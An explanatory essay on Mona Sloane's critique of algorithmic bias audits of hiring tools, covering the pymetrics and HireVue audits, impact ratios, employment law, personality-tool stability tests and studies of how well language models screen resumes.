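# Mona Sloane's critique of algorithmic auditing and the problem of auditability

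## Sloane's argument and the hiring tools it concerned

Algorithmic auditing is the practice of checking an algorithmic system against stated expectations, most often that it obeys the law or treats groups of people alike. The term has no more precise agreed definition. In 2021 and 2022 the sociologist Mona Sloane, then at New York University (NYU), argued that audits of hiring software could do harm, because an audit that checks only for bias between groups may lend credibility to a product whose basic claims are unsound. She made the argument first alone and then with Emanuel Moss, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, and Rumman Chowdhury, who directed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

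### Hiring software around 2020

A hiring tool is software that finds, screens, scores or ranks job applicants. Sloane and her co-authors call such tools "hiring ADS", short for automated decision-making system. Employers rarely use just one. In 2018 the researchers Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke described hiring as a funnel in which an employer sources candidates, screens them, interviews those who remain and selects from a short list. By 2020 automated tools were in use at every stage.

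The most familiar product was the resume parser, which extracts experience and credentials from a resume so that an employer can filter or rank applicants. Other products made bolder inferences. Pymetrics had applicants play computer games and used their scores to predict success in the job. Humantic built personality profiles from resumes, LinkedIn pages and Twitter accounts. HireVue ran video interviews in which applicants spoke to a computer, and it once analysed their faces as well as their words. It has since dropped facial analysis and uses AI only on spoken language, according to The Cavalier Daily's *U.Va.'s Sloane Lab explores how AI is used in the hiring process* (2025).

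Vendors argued that human recruiters are biased and that software is the only way to avoid this bias. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, founding director of NYU's Center for Responsible AI, where Sloane became a senior research scientist, thought it dangerous to take this on faith. Stoyanovich (2020), in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, recalled the resume screener that Amazon built to make its workforce more diverse. The screener learned to prefer men, and marked down resumes that contained the word "women's". Her objection to video analysis was about whether it worked, rather than whether it was biased. She doubted that anyone can predict job performance from a person's appearance or demeanour, and called such a tool "at best an elaborate random number generator".

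### The New York bill

On 27 February 2020, a member of the New York City Council introduced a bill on hiring algorithms. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) described it as an early municipal response to "hiring robots". Under the bill, anyone selling a hiring algorithm in the city would have to show that it had undergone a "bias audit" within the past year and offer the buyer a new audit every year at no extra cost.

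The bill defined a "bias audit" as "an impartial evaluation" of a tool's predicted compliance with the city's anti-discrimination law, as quoted by the law firm Crowell & Moring in *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring* (2020). Critics often said the bill left the term undefined, which is nearly right, since it did not specify how to carry out an audit.

At the council's hearing that November, several witnesses warned of what might follow from the bill's lack of specific audit requirements. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed the bill, arguing that it would "give cover to vendors to continue to sell discriminatory systems". BetaNYC (2020) and ten other civil rights and labour groups feared that a company could comply by running a pro forma audit of itself. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher who had studied vendors' claims, predicted in *Testimony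 of Manish Raghavan before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (2020) that without specific requirements auditors would fall back on comparing the rates at which a tool selects each group. Stoyanovich strongly supported the bill but wanted more than "a rubber stamp", and asked that audits also report whether a tool picks good candidates better than a coin flip would.

Before Sloane wrote about the subject, others already suspected that audits might serve as cover and complained that some tools do not work. She and her co-authors connected these criticisms by explaining why even an honest and competent bias audit will miss the fact that a tool does not work.

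### Three texts

Sloane's op-ed *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* appeared on 17 March 2021 in OneZero, a publication on the blogging platform Medium. (Sloane's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) dates it two months later, but a paper for a conference that ended on 13 May 2021 already cites it.) Sloane wrote that algorithms that turn data about a person into a risk score do the most harm to racial minorities, women, disabled people and the poor, in fields from health care to hiring. She called auditing "potentially impactful" and noted that new start-ups were selling it. She worried that the term had no clear definition, and that audits could become "toothless reputation polishers" or, worse, legitimise technologies "that shouldn't even exist because they are based on dangerous pseudoscience".

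The joint paper followed in May, at a workshop of CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. In *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021) narrowed the subject to hiring and identified the pseudoscience they meant as phrenology and physiognomy, the old practices of reading character from the skull and the face. They wrote that a tool that works exactly as intended is still "a fundamentally broken system" if the intention comes from such pseudoscientific research.

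Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) published a longer version, *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, in the journal *Patterns* on 11 February 2022. Instead of calling the system broken, they argued more carefully that nobody can assess whether it works "as intended" when the intention itself rests on invalid claims. They also discussed a bill in the US Congress and the European Union's draft AI regulation, both of which called for assessments without specifying their content. They still treated the New York bill as a proposal, although the council had passed it three months earlier, on 10 November 2021, as Local Law No. 144 of 2021.

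### The argument in steps

None of the three texts sets the reasoning out step by step. Put together, they support this reconstruction:

1. No definition of an algorithmic audit binds anyone, so the developer of a tool can set the scope of its audit.
2. Measures of bias between groups cannot detect a false claim to knowledge.
3. Some hiring tools rest on false claims to knowledge.
4. A passed audit lends a tool credibility.

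Therefore audits can legitimise tools that should not exist.

A "claim to knowledge" is what a tool's maker must assume for the output to mean anything, for instance that a person's face reveals whether they are honest. Sloane and her co-authors call the origin of such a claim the tool's "epistemological roots".

Sloane and colleagues had decent evidence for the first premise. They reported that auditors had been left to devise their own standards, and that developers often fixed in advance the narrow range of concerns an audit would cover, usually performance by race and gender. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Brookings looked at the early audits of hiring systems that had become public and concluded that auditing would not produce accountability on its own. Yet the argument depends less on this premise than its position suggests. If a legislature adopted a binding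 definition of an audit that required only a comparison between groups, developers would lose their freedom to set the scope, but the other three premises would be unaffected.

The second premise rests more on logic than on evidence. A tool that tossed a coin for each applicant would, over enough applicants, select men and women at the same rate without using any information about them. The third premise is a factual question that someone has to settle for each tool.

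The fourth premise, a prediction about how employers, applicants and regulators will react to a passed audit, has the least support in these texts. They give no case in which a passed audit persuaded somebody to trust an unsound tool. They warn that the New York law might become "a bureaucratic shield for unscrupulous companies", but the same passage allows that it might instead bring real transparency, depending on what auditors end up doing. The conclusion is therefore only that audits *can* legitimise such tools. A single case would make that true, but how often it happens matters much more for policy.

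The words "should not exist" also express a value judgement. Most people would probably accept it for a tool that measures nothing and makes people miss out on jobs, but it is harder to accept for one that predicts performance badly but no worse than the recruiter it replaces. Sloane and colleagues concede that reliable measures of an applicant's likely success "remain elusive", and they do not compare the tools' accuracy with that of human judgement.

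### Three tools in a row

The joint paper's central example is an imaginary employer with two hiring tools, and the paper then adds a third. The first, an outreach tool, finds possible candidates and invites them to apply, but it under-recruits women. The second ranks the resumes that come in by how well they fit the job description. The employer wants more women on its staff, so it audits the ranking tool for gender bias in how it handles language and corrects what it finds.

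The ranker is now fair to everyone it ranks, but it ranks only the people who applied. Suppose the job would suit as many women as men, but because of the outreach tool, 160 men and 40 women apply. The ranker forwards one in ten of each, which is 16 men and 4 women. An auditor who compares its treatment of the sexes finds no difference, but the shortlist is still 80% men. This is why Sloane and colleagues argue that a hiring process is only as accountable as its least accountable tool, and want auditors to judge each tool by its place in the chain.

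They add that the biased tool before the ranker limits how well the ranker can perform. This is exactly true for individuals, since no ranking can recover a woman who never applied, but slightly too strong for proportions. The ranker could raise the share of women it forwards above one in ten, though only by treating the sexes unequally, which the correction had just ended.

The employer now adds an "emotion detection" tool, which analyses a video interview and rates how trustworthy the candidate is. If it passes half of each sex, 8 men and 2 women get through. If the outreach tool is then repaired so that 100 men and 100 women apply, the ranker forwards 10 of each and the video tool passes 5 of each. The numbers of men and women are now equal at every stage, but it is still unknown whether the ten who passed are more trustworthy than the ten who were rejected.

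Women were under-recruited because too few of them reached the ranker, a problem the employer could find by counting and fix by inviting different people. The video tool can't be fixed this way because its problem is the assumption that expressions or pupil dilation reveal a person's inner state. Sloane and colleagues say that such claims have largely failed to show scientific validity, have not been replicated in experiments, and do not support the vendors' further claim to predict job performance. Better data would make the tool's guesses more even-handed, but they would still rest on the same assumption.

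Emotion detection is the easiest case for the paper's argument. Resume ranking also rests on an assumption, that people who resemble past successful hires will succeed too. That assumption may be wrong, but few would call it pseudoscience. Games and personality profiles fall somewhere in between, and the emotion detection example provides no rule for deciding where.

### Who does the auditing

Both versions of the joint paper distinguish auditors by who employs them. Internal auditors work for the company that makes or uses the tool. They can see its data and models, talk to key employees, and start early enough in development to prevent harm before the tool is used on any applicant. But their employer wants the product to do well, which makes it hard for them to report that its founding assumption is false and gives outsiders little reason to trust them if they report that it is sound.

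An external auditor may be a regulator, a specialist firm, or a prospective customer checking a tool before buying it. External auditors have more credibility than internal ones but less access, because without regulation the company largely decides what they can see. Sloane and colleagues still think they are better able to examine a tool's assumptions and how faults pass from one tool to the next. They expect external auditors to do careful work even when the vendor pays, because auditors depend on their reputations. This seems optimistic given the op-ed's remark about reputation polishers. Auditors who depend on vendors for business also have a reason not to tell them that their products have no basis.

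The New York council took up one part of this in its amended text, *Int 1894-2020* (2021), which called for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". People trust an independent auditor's verdict more than a vendor's, which makes the fourth premise more worrying if the audit tests only for bias.

### Better audits, and what Sloane has said since

Sloane and her co-authors still want more auditing, of a better kind. They call robust audits "a crucial step" towards accountability. They want psychologists, social scientists and historians of science to join the lawyers and data scientists who do the work now, and they propose a seven-part template, the socio-technical matrix, to bring a tool's assumptions into the open. *Letter to Council Member Cumbo on Amending Intro 1894-2020*, from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and labour and civil society groups in April 2021,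 raised similar worries but asked for a complete moratorium on such tools instead of the bias audit. That position fits the phrase "shouldn't even exist" more closely than Sloane and her co-authors' does. An audit can expose an unsound tool but can't take it off the market, and BetaNYC and its co-signatories had pointed out that the original bill set no penalty for selling or using a tool that failed.

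Sloane's later work extends this position. Sloane and Moss (2023), in *Assessing the Assessment*, treat audits and algorithmic impact assessments, which are broader studies of a system's effects, as complementary practices that yield different forms of accountability. In *Boolean Clashes*, an April 2025 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, Sloane examined how recruiters use AI-driven search. A recruiter who needs a candidate living in New York City for tax reasons may find that the system ranks someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, at the top, and have no way to learn why. Some recruiters respond by running a range of different searches to confuse the system, then sort the results by hand, guessing at candidates' race or gender as they go. Discrimination can enter there too, so Sloane wants accountability to cover the whole process, including both people and machines. In November 2025 her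 laboratory at the University of Virginia published an index of 100 recruiting tools, based on nearly five years of research. The Cavalier Daily reported that she was surprised by how much work it took to establish what a tool was for and what assumptions it was built on.

In *'A dangerous proposition'*, an excerpt from her May 2026 book *Predicted*, Sloane shifts her criticism again, to prediction itself as a principle for organising society. She objects that it uses data from a collective past to decide an individual's future. This objection would apply even to a hiring tool that measured what its maker said it measured.

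## What a bias audit measures and what it leaves out

The usual measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. An auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool passes, and divides it by the highest group's rate. If 50% of men and 45% of women pass, the women's impact ratio is 0.9. Under the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, where a seemingly neutral practice works against one group. This is only a rule of thumb. With few applicants, a ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, so auditors often also test for statistical significance.

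### A lottery with a perfect score

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 150 of the men and 150 of the women, 30% of each group, would do it well. The employer's first tool is a lottery that draws 100 men and 100 women. Both selection rates are 20%, so the impact ratio is 1. About 60 of the 200 people selected, or 30%, would do the job well, the same share as among the applicants.

A second tool selects 100 men and 75 women. The women's selection rate is 15%, and their impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But 140 of its 175 picks, or 80%, would do the job well. An auditor who looks only at impact ratios will flag this tool and pass the lottery, although only this tool can tell good candidates from bad ones.

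This happens because the ratio depends only on how many people from each group apply and how many are selected. Even if nobody the lottery selected could do the job, its impact ratio would still be 1.

The second tool may still be unfair or unlawful. Suppose its 140 good picks are 80 men and 60 women. It then selects 53% of the men who would do the job well but only 40% of such women. A capable woman it rejects has a real complaint, even though the lottery would have given her only a 20% chance of being selected.

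Some measures of bias do take ability into account. One compares the share of good candidates that a tool selects from each group. The lottery passes this test too, since it selects 20% of the good men and 20% of the good women. But to run the test, an auditor has to know who would have done the job well, and an auditor who knows that can see that the lottery is useless. The impact ratio is popular partly because it doesn't require this information.

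Sloane and her co-authors' second premise is that measures of bias cannot detect a false claim to knowledge. This is right when a tool passes an audit but a little too strong when it fails, because an auditor who sees a bad ratio may look for the cause and find a false assumption.

The lottery lacks validity, the extent to which a tool measures or predicts what its maker says it does. Many hiring tools are sold as measures of a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as adaptability or honesty. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and a test has construct validity if its scores reflect that quality and not something else. A video tool sold as a measure of honesty might treat men and women alike and give the same person the same score every time, even if its scores depended on the room's lighting rather than on honesty.

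### The pymetrics audit

In the summer of 2020, computer scientists at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, a company that tests job applicants with computer games. For each job, the client asks 50 to 100 of its best employees to play twelve games. The company then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database, and recommends applicants who play like those employees.

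pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and all the money arrived before the team delivered its findings. The auditors had the source code, internal documents, the files from seven completed client projects and the full data for one of them. They did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run. Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, put the contract and the budget online, along with the non-compete agreement that the lead auditor had to sign.

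The team asked five questions:

- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying doctored data?
- Would the company catch a data scientist's mistake or misconduct?
- Do any assumptions in preparing the data undermine the bias test?

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported almost all favourable answers in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. The code applied the rule correctly to seven groups, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors tried to sneak a biased model through and failed. Before any release, a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a second data scientist had to review it.

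For the fifth question, the team tested an assumption about missing data, although the question sounds like the one Sloane and her co-authors wanted auditors to ask. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value. The auditors found that groups differed in how much data was missing and in how they played, so the median might suit some groups better than others. They repeated the bias test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still passed at all but the strictest cut-offs.

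Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether pymetrics' games measure human abilities or whether those abilities matter in the job. They explained that, as computer scientists, they were not able to. The company had shown them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results. They had also agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combined groups such as Black women. The paper discloses all of this. The audit was careful, competent and fairly independent, but it left open whether the product works. This also supports the call for psychologists on audit teams.

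Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues on the Northeastern team wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, on their own. In it they stated that the company had "passed this audit", subject to the limits they listed. In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car. The comparison leaves out that an employer seldom learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, whereas a car's owner will notice if it doesn't run.

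### The HireVue audit

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. In April and May 2020, ORCAA looked at one product, a ready-made assessment for students and recent graduates. The assessment used recorded interview answers and games to score applicants on eight qualities, including adaptability and willingness to learn. The highest scorers went on to an interview, and the lowest were rejected.

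ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed HireVue staff, a client, an academic and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical applicants. It asked them how the assessment could fail and what a failure would mean for them. It did not look at the code or training data. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited the auditors' access.

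ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human review because they seemed to contain too little to score. The audit led to the discovery that this rate differed between ethnic groups, which impact ratios alone might have missed. Minority applicants more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by having the algorithm score short answers as well.

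ORCAA did check validity in one narrow sense. It asked whether the algorithm's scores matched those that applicants would have received from trained human raters or on psychometric tests, and found that they did. But matching a human rater proves little if the rater can't tell from a short video whether someone is adaptable. The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, the ones designed around results such as sales or performance reviews.

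Facial analysis is the clearest example of what this approach can miss, because neither ORCAA nor HireVue asked whether a face can reveal qualities such as "emotional intelligence" at all. A year before the audit's release, the Electronic Privacy Information Center had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue. EPIC (2021) argued that the company's claimed measures of such qualities were unproven and prone to bias. By the time of the audit, HireVue was already removing facial analysis from its models. ORCAA recorded concerns that it made applicants uncomfortable and might single out people who cover their head or face. HireVue said it was removing facial analysis because language analysis had improved so much that faces no longer added much.

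When HireVue (2021) announced the audit on 12 January 2021, it quoted ORCAA's verdict accurately, including the words about fairness and bias. But it called the audited product "a representative use case", while ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. In *Industry leadership*, posted on the company's blog that day, Zuloaga (2021) promised more audits "to affirm the efficacy of our solutions", although the first audit had barely examined efficacy.

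The two audits give some support to the first premise, that a developer can set the scope of its own audit. pymetrics negotiated the scope with its auditors and put it in a contract. It is harder to tell who set the scope of HireVue's audit. ORCAA wrote that it had encouraged HireVue to choose a challenging case, and Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA had wanted to look at only one. No rule required either team to ask whether the product worked. Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company, told The Markup that she had turned down clients who demanded to review an audit before its release. Such clients could presumably find a less strict auditor. Brookings noted that the more thorough of the two audits came from academics with other sources of income, and the less thorough from a firm that depends on such contracts.

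### The legal reply

Both audits took their main standard from US employment law, which gives defenders of the bias audit their best argument. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but has very unequal results. Kelly Trindel, one of the pymetrics employees who co-wrote the audit paper, explained that compliance experts call a hiring procedure fair only if it involves neither.

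In a disparate-impact case, an applicant first has to show that a practice affects groups unequally. If the applicant does, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, which for a hiring test usually means producing evidence of validity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less impact. Without unequal impact, the employer never has to show validity, and nothing in Title VII stops it from hiring by lottery.

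On this view a bias audit helps settle a real legal question, and it is unfair to blame it for leaving another one open. That seems right, but anyone who argues this concedes the second premise. It also means that vendors have an odd incentive to adjust their models until their impact ratios look good, because they need evidence of validity most when the ratios are bad. A vendor that does this may never have to prove in court that its models predict anything.

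Federal policy has since weakened the pressure on employers. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order did not change Title VII, so applicants could still sue, but it left more of the enforcement to private lawsuits and to state and city laws. Since employers have to defend a test's validity only when someone challenges its impact, fewer challenges mean less evidence about whether the tests work.

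### Testing bias and competence together

Researchers have recently begun to test the same systems for both bias and competence. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) responded to the warning from Sloane and her co-authors by testing the free versions of eight general-purpose AI platforms available in mid-2025. To test for bias, Webster wrote three resumes, put 18 different names on each to suggest race and sex, and compared each score out of 100 with the score for the same resume without a name. To test competence, Webster submitted the nameless resumes for jobs they didn't match.

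xAI's Grok 3 looked almost perfectly neutral on two of the three resumes, where adding a name did not change its average score. (On the third and weakest resume, adding a name lowered the score by up to 4.8 points.) But for a job in human resources, it gave 92 to an HR manager, 92 to a call-centre manager and 89 to a finance manager. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24.

Webster then invented an applicant for a finance director job who had only worked in the service industry, and filled the resume with finance terms that made no sense in context. For example, the applicant mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave this resume 92, and gave 15 to a well-written service-industry resume without the jargon. So Grok wasn't really scoring at random, since it responded strongly to keywords. But a bias audit would have found nothing wrong with it on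 the first two resumes. Newer models have replaced all of these, and three resumes is a small sample, so the result shows only that the problem can occur in real software.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a larger experiment on nine models. They collected 186 real job descriptions and had AI models write a resume that met all of a job's requirements. They then made better and worse versions by adding or removing one, two or three qualifications, so they knew which applicant in each pair was better qualified. They measured how often a model picked the better applicant, which they call criterion validity. They also gave the models pairs of equally qualified applicants who differed only in signs of race or sex. The right response to these pairs was to decline to choose, and they call the rate at which a model did so discriminant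 validity.

When one qualification separated the two applicants, the models' success rates ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. When three separated them, most models were right more than 95% of the time. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the wrong person.

A model that did well on one kind of validity did not always do well on the other. On software engineering jobs, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equal applicants 96% of the time but picked the better applicant only 72% of the time when they were unequal. Gemma 3 12B picked the better applicant 96% of the time but declined to choose between equals only 37% of the time. Someone who tested only for bias would prefer Llama, although it looked impartial partly because it was reluctant to choose anyone.

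When the researchers forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, the models tended to pick White men least often, though GPT-5 was close to even. The models' average rate of picking the better applicant was nine percentage points lower on real resumes.

These experiments show whether a model can compare a resume with a job description. They rely on the assumption that the applicant with more of the listed qualifications would do the job better. Sloane and her co-authors want auditors to question assumptions of this kind.

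Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, comes closer to that with a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. Coston converts the algorithm's scores into a probability for each outcome and compares the errors person by person. The algorithm passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the intended outcome better. A lottery would normally fail this test if the two outcomes were about equally common, because it would predict both equally badly.

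Coston had no hiring data and used law school records instead. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict first-year law school grades. It passed the test for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, the model's score predicted race with less error than it predicted first-year grades, overall grades or passing the bar exam. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the students were white, so a model that always predicted "probably white" would also do well. Another of Coston's results does not depend on the proportions. The model scored the white student higher in 89% of pairs of one white and one non-white student, but it scored the better student higher in only 63% of pairs where one had above-median first-year grades and the other had below-median grades.

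A version of the model that Coston trained to hide race also failed. A model may fail because there is too little data, so failure doesn't prove that it is invalid. But if a model keeps failing with plenty of data, Coston advises developers to reconsider whether they are predicting the right thing, or should be predicting at all, before adjusting the model.

### Testing from the outside

An auditor's choice of which results to check matters more than access to the code. Zuloaga told The Markup that ORCAA, O'Neil's firm, looked at how the algorithm affected people, and Brookings criticized the HireVue audit because ORCAA had not examined the models directly. But Webster found out what was wrong with Grok by submitting resumes and reading the scores, without seeing any code. An auditor who followed the lottery's 200 picks for a year would also find out what was wrong with the lottery. The Northeastern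 team had all the code it asked for and still did not learn whether the games worked.

Checking the right results is hard in hiring, however. Employers can see how their hires perform, but not how rejected applicants would have performed. They usually judge performance by managers' ratings, which have their own biases. If managers overrate confident speakers, a video tool that rewards confident speech will predict their ratings well, and an auditor who checks only how well it predicts those ratings will conclude that it works.

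## How the authors propose to audit a tool's assumptions

The third premise, that some hiring tools rest on false claims to knowledge, needs checking one tool at a time. An auditor first has to know what a tool's maker assumes, and makers seldom write that down. Sloane and colleagues designed the socio-technical matrix to document these assumptions. For each of its seven elements, the matrix lists questions to ask and suggests where to find the answers.

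| Element | Question | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | What is its name? | Sales material |
| Funnel stage | At what stage of hiring does it operate? | Sales material, compared with the stages of the hiring funnel |
| Goal | What is it for? | Sales material; interviews with developers and with hiring managers who use the tool |
| Data | What data do its makers and users feed into it, in training, testing and operation? | The same interviews; the data itself |
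| Function | How does it work, and what does it optimise for? | The same interviews; the models and the product |
| Assumption | Why is it useful, and how does data about an applicant relate to what the manager wants? | The same interviews |
| Epistemological roots | Where do the assumptions come from, and what have critics said about them? | Archives, interviews, and observation of developers and managers at work |

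The authors say audits at the time might cover a tool's goal, data and function, but generally ignored its assumptions, where those assumptions came from, and the effect of other tools in the hiring funnel. The pymetrics audit fits this description, since the Northeastern team learned a great deal about the code but did not ask where the idea of judging applicants by games came from.

Developers already had templates for documenting their datasets and models, and checklists for confirming that they had thought about a problem. The matrix is meant for outsiders too, including job applicants, and completing it requires documents rather than assurances. Outsiders can fill in the first rows from advertisements, case studies and trademark filings, but they will struggle with data and function, which usually require the company's help. The authors describe the same trade-off between access and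 independence for external auditors.

### Four tools in the matrix

The authors completed the matrix for four screening tools, which they chose to cover four qualities that employers look for. In short form, the 2022 version looks like this:

| Tool | Goal | Data | Assumption | Epistemological roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiretual | Experience | Resumes, professional and social media profiles, its own database | A person's profile can be matched to job fit | Social network theory: your connections reveal your identity |
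| Codility | Skill | Coding exercises | Coding test results predict job skills | Vocational aptitude testing: test scores predict ability |
| Pymetrics | Ability | Game scores of applicants and workers | Gameplay predicts job success | Eugenics: intelligence and ability are innate, and testing can reveal them |
| Humantic | Personality | Resumes, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles | Personality predicts job fit | Personality types: personality is stable over time and predicts performance |

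The entries under "assumption" mostly repeat what the vendor advertises, and an auditor would need something more specific to test. pymetrics, for example, trains each model to tell a client's best employees from other people in its database. This helps the client only if the traits that distinguish those employees from people in the database also distinguish them from the client's weaker employees. Suppose a bank's good and bad analysts all play the company's games cautiously. The model will learn to recommend cautious players, which won't help the bank find good analysts. An auditor could check for this by asking the weaker analysts to play the games too. (The company's confidential validation studies may have dealt with this.) An auditor could go into this much detail in the matrix, but the published example doesn't show how.

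### From an assumption to a test

Sloane and colleagues describe a test for one assumption. Sellers of personality assessments assume that personality changes little over time, which is why they think it can predict how someone will do in a job. If so, a tool's personality score for an applicant should not change when something irrelevant changes, such as the file format of the resume. An outside auditor can check this without seeing any code by submitting the same resume in two formats.

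The authors acknowledge that psychologists increasingly disagree about whether personality is stable over a lifetime. The file-format test doesn't depend on the answer, because a PDF and a plain-text copy of a resume describe the same person on the same day. If a tool scores them differently, at least one score is wrong.

Sloane also belonged to a team that ran such tests on two products, Humantic AI and Crystal. Rhea, Markey and colleagues reported on the audit, which had 94 participants, in *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (2022) and, at greater length, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022). The team changed one feature of the input at a time and compared the two sets of scores. It required a correlation of at least 0.90 between them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is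 no relationship.

Both products fell short, giving different scores for a person's resume and LinkedIn profile. Crystal also often gave a different personality score when the same resume was submitted as plain text instead of a PDF, and Humantic's scores changed when a resume included a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile. Humantic also linked records about people to one another, often incorrectly, and these links persisted. An applicant's score could therefore depend on data that the applicant had not submitted or that belonged to someone else. Comparing selection rates between men and women would be unlikely to reveal any of these problems.

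Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid test. Their conclusion is a little strict as a general rule, because an unreliable test can still predict something. In classical test theory, a test's correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.80 could in principle have a correlation of 0.89. But 0.90 was a generous standard for comparing two file formats of one resume, because both contain the same words and there is no good reason for their scores to differ at all.

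Other comparisons are harder to judge. People write different things on LinkedIn than on a resume, so a vendor could argue that a somewhat different score is reasonable. Sloane and colleagues suggest that risk scores in predictive policing should also stay the same if only a person's ZIP code changes. A police department might reply that where someone lives is relevant to the risk. An auditor has to decide which changes should not affect the score before running a stability test, and people disagree about this for some inputs.

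The results describe both products as they were in early 2022 or before, and either may work differently now. A vendor could quickly fix the file-format problem by converting every resume to plain text before scoring it. The product would then pass that part of the audit, but this wouldn't show whether its scores reflect personality.

A tool that worked out each applicant's star sign from their date of birth would also pass. It would give an applicant the same result whatever the file format, social media profile or year, but that result wouldn't help an employer choose an accountant. The longer account makes the general point that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Failing a stability test can therefore show that a tool is unsound, but passing doesn't show that it is sound. If employers or regulators treated a pass as proof that a tool works, a stability audit could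 lend credibility to a useless tool, as Sloane and her co-authors fear a bias audit will.

### Two origins for one tool

Sloane and colleagues changed the last row of the matrix between the two versions of the paper. In 2021 they traced Humantic to physiognomy, "the idea that personality traits are discernible from appearance", and in 2022 they traced it to personality types. They did not change the entries for Humantic's goal, data, function or assumption.

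The second answer fits better. Both versions list a resume, a LinkedIn profile and a Twitter profile as Humantic's data. A profile may include a photograph, but nothing in either table suggests that the product judged applicants by their faces. In 2021 the authors were already proposing to test personality tools for stability, which makes little sense as a test of physiognomy. An auditor who thought a tool read character from appearance would swap the photographs and check whether the scores changed, while one who thought it relied on fixed personality traits would swap the file formats.

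The choice of root therefore affects both what an auditor tests and how bad the tool sounds. The same three people gave two answers within a year, so two separate teams could easily disagree. Teams would probably disagree about Hiretual, too. The authors trace Hiretual, which reads resumes, to social network theory, but they also say that the resume has its own long history as a stand-in for an applicant's merit, and that auditors should examine it. A second assessor could defensibly have named "the history of the resume" as the root instead.

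Disagreement between assessors matters less if the matrix is only meant to produce ideas for tests, since two assessors with different ideas will together run more tests. It would matter a great deal if a regulator used the last row to approve or ban products. Sloane and colleagues ask whether a tool gives the same person the same score twice. Someone could check the matrix for consistency too, by giving two teams the same product and comparing what they write.

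### Eugenics and the ability test

The most provocative entry in the table is "eugenics", in the pymetrics column. The authors use the word for the idea that intelligence and ability are innate and that tests can reveal them, which they say in a note social scientists have debunked. But eugenics was a movement to control who had children, and someone can believe that ability is partly innate without supporting it. The pymetrics games also don't depend on ability being innate. They could work by detecting habits that people learned at school, provided those habits lasted long enough to matter in the job.

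Even if the label is fair, it doesn't show that the games fail. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, the statistic that psychologists use to measure the validity of hiring tests. Few people would give up correlation because of its origin. A discreditable origin does count against a claim when it is the only reason anyone ever had for believing it, but it counts for much less once other people have tested the claim.

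Psychologists usually measure the validity of a conventional ability test as the correlation between people's scores and their supervisors' ratings of their work. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, presented the averages they had calculated a year earlier from decades of such studies. The last column below converts each average, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. Choosing people at random would give 50.

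| Method | Validity | Above-average performers per 100 people with above-average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.42 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61 |
| Ability test | 0.31 | 60 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56 |
| Other "Big Five" personality traits | 0.06 to 0.11 | 52 to 54 |
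| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52 |

These are averages, and the results vary widely. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of the range runs from 0.18 to 0.66.

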